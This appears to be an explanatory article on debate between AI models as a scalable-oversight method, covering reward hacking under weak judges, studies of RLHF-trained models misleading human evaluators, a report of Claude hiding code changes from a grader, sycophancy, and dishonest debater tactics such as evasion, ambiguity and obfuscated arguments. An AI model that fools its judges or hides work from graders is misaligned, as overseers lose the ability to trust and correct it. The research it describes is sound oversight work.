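# Debate between AI systems as a way for non-experts to judge superhuman proposals

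## The problem: judging work that the judge cannot check

Debate is a proposed method for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems on work that the supervisor cannot check. Two strong AI models, the *debaters*, argue for opposing answers to a question, or one offers a solution and the other attacks it. A weaker *judge*, who may be a person or a smaller model, reads the arguments and decides which side is right. Each debater is rewarded for convincing the judge. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018, hoping that a judge who could neither find nor verify an answer alone might still tell which debater is defending the truth.

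Debate is one of several methods called *scalable oversight*. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for supervision that stays reliable after AI models have surpassed people at most of the skills a task requires. The usual training methods don't ensure this, because they rely on a judge's opinion of the model's output.

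### Training on judgments

A developer first trains a language model to predict text and then uses reinforcement learning to make it useful. The model produces many outputs, each receives a score (the reward), and training shifts the model towards outputs that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues worked out the basic method on Atari games and simulated robots. A person watches two short clips of the system's behavior and picks the better one. An algorithm looks for the reward function that best explains the person's choices, the system trains against that function, and the person compares new clips. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took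 less than an hour of the evaluator's time.

Training a language model works in much the same way. People grade or compare the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their verdicts, and the language model trains against those predictions, since asking a person about every output would cost too much. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the people with a language model judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) think RLAIF could become the dominant way of training on tasks that have no answer key. They also consider it natural for developers to use one generation of model to judge the next, which would routinely make the judge weaker than the model it judges.

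Either way, the model learns to produce what the judge approves. This caused trouble in an early OpenAI experiment, in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object while evaluators watched through a camera. The robot instead learned to hold its empty hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a successful grasp. The researchers could see that the hand was empty, so they were able to fix the problem by adding visual cues that helped the evaluators judge depth.

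The problem grows as the work gets harder to judge. Suppose a model answers correctly a fraction *a* of the time, and the judge approves right answers at rate *t* and wrong answers at rate *f*. The average reward is then *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*. Training can increase it by raising *a* (more right answers), *t* (clearer right answers) or *f* (more convincing wrong answers). Only the last is a problem. Turning a wrong answer into a right one increases the expected reward by *t* − *f*. With a competent judge, *f* is low and this gain is large. As the work moves beyond the judge's competence, *f* rises towards *t* and the incentive to be right shrinks towards zero.

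*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward by exploiting errors in the scoring. It can occur even when the judge rarely errs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that an occasionally wrong evaluator is good enough until it makes the final decision in a process that runs for thousands of iterations, because that process will find the cases where the evaluator errs and build on them. Some errors also do more harm than others. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, observe that rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, whereas approving a bad one teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

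Model judges have some fairly well-known biases. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists biases towards longer answers, answers in a particular position and the judge's own style of output. Some evidence suggests that model judges are also less reliable on better work. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) compared outputs from 32 models and found that judges agreed less on better outputs (a rank correlation of −0.51). However, the drop was modest, and agreement is only a rough stand-in for accuracy. Human judges also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, according to research reviewed in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to its GPT-4o model.

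### Three kinds of output

How much this matters depends on what the model has produced. A person can check some work directly. Anyone can see whether a robot has done a backflip, and a reader with an hour can compare a summary with the article it summarizes. A careless or hurried judge may still make mistakes on such work, but more care and time will fix those mistakes.

Other work is far beyond any reader, but a machine can check it. For example, in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge instead released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program,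 the kernel, checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds. First, the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in a shared library called Mathlib, matches what mathematicians mean by it. Second, the code compiles. Third, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Fourth, several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran all 175,187 files through Lean's kernel and found no errors. His own attempt at a readable account stood at 265 pages the next day and still rested on thirteen hypotheses he had not proved. Mathematicians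 could therefore rely on the result well before they understood the argument for it. Only the first ground required human judgment, and experts can settle it by reading a short formal statement and checking that it means what it should.

Machine checks are rarely this complete. A program that passes its tests may fail on an input that nobody tested, and a model in training may try to cheat the test. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that in some training exercises Claude hid code changes from the automated grader in order to pass.

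Some proposals can be checked with neither an answer key nor a proof checker. Suppose an AI system drafts a ten-year research plan or a reform of a country's pensions. A reader can confirm the sums and look up the references, but can't confirm that the plan would work better than its alternatives. No formal language expresses that claim in a way a proof checker could test, and the evidence from trying the plan may arrive years after somebody has to decide. Kenton and colleagues add smaller examples, such as summaries of very long records of what a coding agent did, open-ended research, and choices that trade one value against another. Debate is meant for all of these cases. Where an answer key or a proof checker is available, Kenton and colleagues say, a developer would simply use it.

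### Early evidence from human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at convincing people without making it better at the task. The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the QuALITY dataset, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem from APPS, a collection of programming challenges.

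For the reading task, the researchers trained the model against two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other from the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, which was roughly how the evaluators had checked programs in a pilot. They then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, who had three minutes per question and could refer to the story. They also hired 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

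The table shows results from Wen and colleagues. Training barely changed correctness, but approval rose in all three set-ups, and the evaluators became worse at judging the outputs. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right.

| Set-up | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
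|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than guessing at random. The evaluators were still making an effort, and those who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more coherent and the evidence they invented was more believable. The wrong programs became harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full test suite, against 58.3% for the untrained model's,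 but it passed every test the evaluator tried.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) casts serious doubt on how much of this comes from RLHF as developers practice it. Their review of the code found that the training software cut each story off after 482 tokens, which in some 86 to 88% of cases left too little to determine the answer. The reward model did not receive the story. In the terms used above, *t* − *f* was close to zero by construction, because the model usually lacked the information to answer correctly and the reward model could not check its answers against the story, so training could only teach the model to be persuasive.

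Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they truncated the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the human evaluations. In the version of the critique posted as *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues replied that such truncation is common in popular training software, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate supervisors who have no time to check a long source.

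The critics have the stronger case about ordinary RLHF, and the percentages in the table should not be quoted as its typical effect. But the evidence still supports the narrower claim that a model trained against a judge that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones can learn to fool people who are in a somewhat better position than that judge. This is close to the situation that worries researchers, except that here the model was as ignorant as its judge, whereas a superhuman system might well know the right answer. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead and that this has happened in commercial systems. Kenton and colleagues later found the effect without any missing text. When they trained a model on mathematics problems against a weaker judge, its reward rose while its accuracy fell.

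### Studying the problem before it arrives

Testing whether a method lets people supervise work beyond their ability requires someone who knows which of their verdicts were correct. The usual solution is *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues turned into an experimental design. Researchers pick a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants use the method under study to try to get reliable answers from the model, without consulting the experts or anything the experts have written. Once the participants are satisfied, the experts mark the result. The aim is to find methods that work at the first attempt, so that people could still use them when no experts can mark the results.

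In a first trial, Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by replacing the experts with multiple-choice questions that had known answers. Participants could chat with an unreliable AI assistant, but there was no debate. One set of 100 questions came from MMLU, a collection of specialized exam questions, and another came from QuALITY, where participants had five minutes with a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. On MMLU, participants scored 57% alone and 75% with the assistant, which scored 66% at best on its own. On QuALITY, the figures were 49%, 77% and 67%. Published estimates for experts are 90% on MMLU and 93.5% on QuALITY.

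People and the model together did better than either alone, which was encouraging, but the participants were overconfident. On the MMLU questions where their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, they were right 81% of the time. A supervisor without an answer key has no way to find such mistakes. The trial was also small and somewhat favorable to the method. The researchers left out two of the ten participants because they had done too well unaided to count as non-experts, and participants learned the correct answer after each question.

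Most recent work on debate keeps this structure and puts a weaker model in the non-expert's place. Elasky and colleagues, for instance, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the debater and the older Opus 4.5 as the judge on a set of abstract logic puzzles. Working alone, Opus 4.6 could solve 60.5% of the puzzles and Opus 4.5 could solve 28.8%. The researchers hide the answer key from the judge and use it afterwards to count correct verdicts. This lets them compare debate with other arrangements, such as *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues without an opponent.

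This design works only for questions whose answers somebody already knows, such as exam questions, puzzles and programs with test suites. That excludes research plans and pension reforms. The results apply to those subjects only if judging an argument about a plan is enough like judging an argument about a puzzle. Elasky and colleagues describe the transfer of their findings to such subjects as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

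## The debate game and the argument that honesty should win

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set debate up as a game between two AI models, whom they call Alice and Bob. It has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
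4. The judge reads the answers and statements and picks the winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses (the game is *zero-sum*), so each debater does best by making its own victory as likely as possible.

The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing". Each debater picks its own answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The hope is that both will learn to pick the true answer and argue for it well. Experimenters often assign one debater a false answer, however, as Irving and colleagues did in their experiment. They reason that if an honest debater beats every liar, a debater free to choose will choose honesty.

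Debate is mainly a training method. A developer runs many debates and rewards the winners. After training, the developer can skip the debate and stop once the model has stated its answer. As in RLHF, a reward model can judge most debates in place of people. Alice and Bob can be copies of the same model, which keeps them evenly matched, whereas a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob couldn't refute.

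### One path through a tree of arguments

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which favors Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which favors Bali again. The debate ends when one debater resigns, no longer believing that another statement could change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence is not a reason to stop, since the judge may have felt sure of Bali after the first two answers only because nobody had mentioned passports.

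The full case for Bali or Alaska would cover beaches, prices, the weather in February and every objection to every point. It forms a tree in which each statement branches into all the possible replies. Nobody could read the whole tree, and the debate shows only one path through it. That path is good evidence about the rest if both debaters always choose their strongest reply, because when the strongest reply fails, the weaker ones would have failed too. The same logic explains two rules that would seem odd in a debate between people. A debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's arguments. And if Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has conceded that Bali beats Alaska.

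The board game Go works similarly. A novice can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but can count the score at the end of a game between two champions. The result is evidence about the moves that led to it.

### Debate without a judge

AI researchers also use "debate" for a different method, *multi-agent debate*, in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own over a few rounds and then usually take a majority vote. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) reported that this beat a single model on six kinds of task. In this method, the models are not rewarded for defeating each other and do not have to convince a weaker judge.

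Much of the benefit of group discussion among models seems to come from the vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran five copies of a small open model on seven benchmarks. A single copy averaged 72%, the best form of discussion 74%, and a vote with no discussion 77%. This is a warning about such discussion, but it has little bearing on whether an argument between rivals helps a weaker judge, which is the subject of the rest of this account.

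### The argument in four premises

Irving and colleagues rest their proposal on one central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as a claim to test for each kind of question and judge. Someone who wants to rely on debate to accept or reject a proposal needs somewhat more than this, and the argument is easier to examine as four premises:

1. If an answer is wrong, the opponent can find a flaw in it.
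2. A judge who sees the flaw can recognize it, and invented flaws do not sway the judge equally.
3. Training on verdicts leads the debaters towards best play.
4. Correct verdicts are enough to act on a proposal.

If premises 1 and 2 hold, a debater who gives a wrong answer loses to a competent opponent, while one who gives a right answer faces only invented flaws and survives them. Honesty is therefore the best strategy for both sides, and the game has an honest *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither debater can do better by changing only its own. In the terms of the previous section, exposing real flaws lowers *f*, the rate at which the judge approves wrong answers, and resistance to invented flaws keeps *t*, the approval rate for right answers, from falling too. Debate restores the incentive to be right only if it widens the gap between *t* and *f*.

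Premise 3 is needed because an honest equilibrium might exist without training ever reaching it. Irving and colleagues worry, for example, that two debaters might become honest and forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, so that whichever one starts lying again wins. Premise 4 concerns what happens after the verdict, since a judge who is right 95% of the time may be reliable enough to provide training rewards but not to make a decision that nobody can reverse.

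*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists similar requirements: a way to handle arguments whose flaws nobody can find, good human input, guarantees that training explores enough strategies, and a setting in which no single mistake does much harm.

### What a judge with little time can settle

The main theoretical support for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows like a *polynomial*, a fixed power of the question's length such as its square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a fast algorithm can answer. NP contains those where a fast algorithm can check the evidence for a "yes", just as a completed sudoku grid is easy to check even though a large one may be hard to fill in. PSPACE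 contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP. It includes the question of who wins a board game with a limited number of moves if both sides play perfectly.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm, *H*, and ask which questions *H* can answer with different kinds of help. In the table, *q* is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

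| Help the judge receives | What the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) | P |
| One model offers evidence *x* | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| A second model replies with *y* | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| The models alternate for polynomially many turns | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …) | PSPACE |

A small formula shows why alternation helps. Let *x*, *y* and *z* each be 0 or 1, and suppose Alice claims that

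∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z*: *x* + *y* + *z* = 2.

Alice chooses *x*, then Bob chooses *y*, then Alice chooses *z*. The claim is true, and Alice can always win by opening with *x* = 1. If Bob answers 0 she plays 1, and if he answers 1 she plays 0. The judge only has to add three digits. If Alice must instead choose *z* before Bob chooses *y*, the claim becomes false, because Bob can pick a value that makes the sum wrong whatever she chose. In both cases, the player with the true position can win however the other player moves.

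With three variables, a judge could try all eight combinations. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, but the debate still lasts only 100 moves, and the judge checks only one combination. However, the players must play well. If Alice opens with *x* = 0, Bob answers 0 and wins, even though her claim was true and the judge added correctly.

The general theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE there is a fast judge for whom optimal play, over polynomially many turns, gives the right answer. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, credits this result to Chandra and Stockmeyer in 1976. Irving and colleagues later proposed using it to train AI models.

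One of their examples, counting prime numbers, looks more like an argument. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must also give a count for each half of the range. The true counts are 15 and 10, so she has to inflate one of them, say by claiming 11 primes between 51 and 100. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and after about seven rounds they disagree about a single number, such as 91. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Bob wins. For a range up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take about 100 rounds, but the judge would still only have to do some additions and test one number.

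### How much the judge has to read

Polynomially many turns might still be more than a person can read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, therefore ask how little of a debate a judge can get away with inspecting. They define the *Debate Query Complexity* (DQC) of a yes-or-no function *f* as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that a judge must look at to decide it correctly. Their main theorem is

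PSPACE/poly = { *f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ *O*(log *n*) },

where *n* is the length of the question in bits. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with some extra advice, which may depend on the length of the question but not on its content. In words, the problems that debate can settle efficiently are exactly those for which the judge's reading grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

The proof uses *cross-examination*. The judge's check of a debate is a computation that can be drawn as a circuit of *m* simple gates. After the debate, Alice writes down the value of every gate. If she has cheated, either the final value goes against her or some gate's output does not follow from its inputs, and Bob points to that gate. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ *m* bits, and three more bits for the gate's output and its two inputs. The total of log₂ *m* + 3 is about 23 bits for a circuit of a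 million gates and 43 bits for a trillion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a question a million bits long needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is close to the minimum for a question in which every bit matters.

A forerunner, *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995), proved that a judge who flips coins can settle any PSPACE question, with some chance of error, after reading a fixed number of bits of the debate. That number excludes the bits of the question itself, which DQC includes.

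These results greatly weaken the objection that a debate about a huge piece of work must be too long to judge. But Alice may still have to write out an enormous computation, and Bob still has to find the one bad step in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and they leave open what happens when the judge is a person or a language model instead of a known circuit.

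### What the analogy assumes about people

Irving and colleagues call the PSPACE result an analogy and acknowledge its two largest simplifications, a judge who has limited time but never errs and debaters who have unlimited computing power. Unlimited computing power guarantees premise 1, because Bob can always work out which half of Alice's count is false. Real debaters have limited computing power, so premise 1 may not hold for them. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) recount in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that Beth Barnes identified the resulting problem in 2020. One debater can produce a false argument, now called an *obfuscated argument*, that an equally capable opponent cannot refute efficiently.

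Premise 2 holds if the judge makes no errors, but people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and a debate that follows a single path may be decided by a fact that both debaters know but the judge wrongly rejects. The theorem also lets the judge apply a rule without understanding its subject matter. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow their dispute to one inference: forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, and the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, so the free functor is unique. Someone who knows none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. Experiments are needed to test whether people can do this reliably when a debater is trying to slip a bad inference past them. Much informal reasoning can't be reduced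 to such steps.

Finally, a debate has to reach something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) formalizes this worry: if debaters face no penalty for what they say and each only wants to persuade, there is an equilibrium in which their statements carry no information and a rational judge can do no better than ignore them. The prime-counting debate avoids this problem because the judge can test 91. A debate about a ten-year research plan needs an equivalent test, and it is often unclear what that would be.

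A fast judge can also test the claims of a single powerful adviser by asking random questions, and theorems in complexity theory show that this approach, like debate, covers all of PSPACE. But *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that those theorems fail when the computation depends on a "black box" that one can consult but not look inside, which is a natural way to model human judgment. Competition between two advisers still allows efficient checking in that case.

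### The first experiment

The 2018 experiment used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues first trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognize a digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time, compared with 48.2% for four pixels. In the debates, both debaters saw the whole image, but the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels until they reached the limit of four or six.

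| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar not committed to one digit | Debate, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

In the middle version, the judge chose among all ten digits and the liar won if the judge made any mistake. Debate raised accuracy by 15 and 11.5 points in this version, which is the closest comparison with random pixels. The larger gains came from making the liar name a false digit at the start and stick to it, and the judge then compared only the two claimed digits. Irving and colleagues used a test that favored the liar. They played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted an image as a loss for the honest debater if any of these lies succeeded.

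The result is a fair demonstration that evidence chosen by two rivals can be far more informative than a random sample, but it is much weaker evidence about debate between trained models. The debaters were not trained. They chose each pixel by simulating 10,000 continuations of the game and using the judge itself to evaluate how each would end. They could not lie about a pixel or use language to mislead the judge. The experiment also compared their choices with random pixels, not with pixels picked by a single well-informed adviser.

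The lies that still succeeded mostly involved the digits 8 and 9, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. An honest debater could see black pixels where an 8 would have ink, but couldn't use them to refute the lie because the rules allowed debaters to show only non-black pixels.

Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued in ordinary language about which it was. Each player could reveal a single pixel to the judge. Suppose Alice says truthfully that a small rectangle contains a cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for "dog", has to say the green is a blade of grass, and Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie commits Bob to further claims, until one of them can be checked by revealing a pixel. The researchers found lying extremely difficult in informal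 play, but they ran no formal experiment.

### Cases where best play doesn't favor the truth

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a simple model for calculating when honesty wins. In the model, the world is a long list of features, each with a value. Both debaters know all the values, and the correct answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on them. Each debater gives an answer and may then reveal *N* features, one at a time. The judge updates correctly on the value of each revealed feature but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to reveal. A debater scores well if its answer is close to the judge's final belief and the opponent's answer is far from it. A debate *promotes truth* if best play always leads to the true answer.

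An honest debater can win when the answer depends on at most *N* features, where *N* is the number each debater can reveal. For example, if the question is whether a ten-part machine is sound and each debater can reveal ten features, the honest debater can go through every part, and the opponent cannot prevent the judge from reaching the right answer.

Now suppose the machine has 20 parts, all of them sound, and the judge starts out thinking each part has a 50% chance of being broken. The honest debater shows that ten parts work, while the opponent spends its turns on irrelevant features. The judge is left with ten unknown parts and correctly calculates, from its starting belief, that the chance of all of them working is 1 in 1,024. The debaters are rewarded for matching the judge's final belief, so the best answer for either of them is about 0.1%, even though the true chance is 100% and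 neither has lied.

A dishonest debater can also stall. Kovařík and Carey describe questions on which it can reveal an alarming fact that has an equally unlikely explanation, so the honest debater has to spend one or more turns explaining it away. They suggest that if the result depends heavily on who speaks last, the debate is probably far from the truth. But the verdict can also be wrong when the order makes no difference, as in the case of the 20 parts.

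Kovařík and Carey recognize that much of this failure arises because debaters in their model can reveal facts but can't make general claims. If the honest debater could say that all 20 parts work and challenge the opponent to name a broken one, a single exchange would settle the dispute, as in the formulas above. Real debates allow such claims, which Kovařík and Carey think are probably critical to debate's success. But the difficulty remains for the many real questions that depend on the combined weight of numerous small considerations, with no single flaw to name.

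*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) presents a model in which the outcome can depend on whether the truth is easy to argue for. Debaters who know the right answer take turns committing to one of two answers, each seeing the earlier choices, and then present evidence to a judge who takes it at face value. With two debaters, any disagreement ends with equal amounts of evidence on each side, and the answer that is slightly easier to support wins. Both debaters therefore choose that answer from the start, whether it is true or false, even if they would mildly prefer the judge to pick the other one. No debate takes place, so the judge has no warning when the answer is false. With a third debater, ties no longer occur, and the debaters' mild preferences decide the outcome instead. The model is very stylized, but it gives a good reason not to treat agreement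 between debaters as proof.

### When the debaters have to learn the judge

All these arguments assume that the debaters know how the judge decides, but in training they have to work it out from successive verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this learning problem, and its results complicate premise 3.

If a proposer is always right, the critic loses every debate whatever it does. Scoring critics by their worst-case losses therefore makes every strategy look equally good, including one that always helps the proposer. Lechner and colleagues construct an example in which a proposer facing such a critic has a one-in-four chance of starting with a false answer, winning, and repeating it forever. Counting only the losses that the critic could have avoided cuts the expected number of wrong answers in this example to at most 1.5,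 however long training lasts. But in another of their examples, rival debaters scored this way can get half of the questions wrong, while two debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's standard make at most one mistake. Cooperating debaters could also agree on a convincing lie, which is why Irving and colleagues made the debaters rivals.

Judge errors also do more damage in debate than in learning from labeled examples, where *k* wrong labels typically add roughly *k* mistakes. Lechner and colleagues construct debate problems that a learner can master with *d* mistakes under a perfect judge, but on which *k* wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*. These are worst cases, and judge errors may do much less damage in training on real questions. Still, a judge whose error rate seems tolerable in single debates may train a model poorly.

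## Obfuscated arguments: when nobody can find the flaw

Premise 1, that an opponent can find a flaw in any wrong answer, may not hold when the debaters have limited computing power. Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and others, initially at OpenAI, spent much of 2019 and 2020 testing debate with human debaters. They found several dishonest tactics that better rules could counter, and one that none of the rules they tried could counter.

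### Physics debates between people

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the first half-year of this work. People who understood physics stood in for highly capable AI models and debated in front of judges who didn't understand it. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that call for understanding more than calculation. For example, if an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water and melts, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same? The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

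At first the debaters exchanged messages of up to 350 characters, and online crowd workers judged the debates. Many of them rushed. The team later accepted only judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. Debates still failed to work reliably when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them, so inattention was not the main problem.

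Dishonest debaters could often avoid discussing the weak part of their case. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest side pretended not to understand the question and asked one of its own. Dishonest debaters also won by framing the problem in an unhelpful way and then making claims that were each true but together suggested the wrong answer. An honest debater who spent the debate attacking this framing did worse than one who got to present a case first.

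The table lists the main tactics and the rule that the researchers adopted against each.

| Tactic | Rule change |
|---|---|
| Evading questions and steering away from weak points | Debate proceeds in rounds. Each side states a few short claims and objects to the other's, and the next round deals with one disputed claim only. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. |
| Misleading framing | Both sides must build a case of their own. Either can also make the dispute about whether the other's claims, even if true, support its answer. |
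| Ambiguous terms | Cross-examination |
| Stalling by returning to the same pointless question | A debater pays a small part of its score to choose which claim comes next. A debater who knows where a real flaw is earns this back by winning. |
| Overstating certainty | Debaters state probabilities and score by their accuracy. Otherwise, someone who claims 99.99% when the right figure is 98% would look better 98% of the time. |

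The team tested these rules mostly on themselves and changed them whenever a debate exposed a loophole. The experiments are therefore good evidence of how a dishonest debater can win, but we can't reliably estimate from them how often that would happen.

### Cross-examination

Ambiguity became a bigger problem once each round dealt with a single claim, because the judge then saw little of the surrounding argument. Suppose Alice, the dishonest debater, argues that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice plus the air inside it. If Bob disputes that the displacement increases, Alice says she meant the ice alone, which does displace more. If he disputes that the tub overflows, she says she meant the ice plus the air. Each reply sounds reasonable on its own, and Bob has only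 250 characters to explain the switch to a judge who doesn't know what displacement is.

Cross-examination, which needs debaters that can be copied, works as follows:

1. When Alice makes her claim, the system saves a copy of her as she is at that moment.
2. Later, Bob asks the copy whether the iceberg's displacement includes the air. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it can't tell which answer would help Alice now.
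3. If the copy says "only the ice", Bob attacks the conclusion. The ice may displace more water without the total increasing.
4. If the copy says "the ice and the air", Bob attacks the first step. The air doesn't sink lower but escapes.
5. If the copy answers differently when Bob repeats the question, he shows the judge the contradiction.

The questioning takes place outside the main debate, and the judge reads only the answer Bob chooses to quote. Alice must therefore decide what she means when she first makes a claim, or risk contradicting herself.

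Human debaters can't be copied, so the researchers used substitutes for copies. In one version, a questioner surprised by an answer could go back to the point where the disputed term first came up and argue differently from there, though this relied on good faith. In another, a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate answered for the debater.

If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions where a "yes" may need an exponentially long proof. But it also makes training harder, because a debater has to agree with its own copies while staying unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the resulting game has no equilibrium, which would be a problem for premise 3.

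### A flaw that neither side can locate

The tactic that survived these rules first appeared in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, in which Barnes argued both sides. She was sure that without friction the jets must reach equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that one jet would go farther. She was fairly confident this argument was wrong, yet she couldn't find the mistake.

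In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described the general problem and named it. An *obfuscated argument* meets four conditions:

1. Its conclusion is false, and both debaters know this.
2. A small number of false steps make it invalid.
3. It has too many steps for anyone to find a false one by searching.
4. Neither debater knows where the false steps are.

All the honest debater can say is that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

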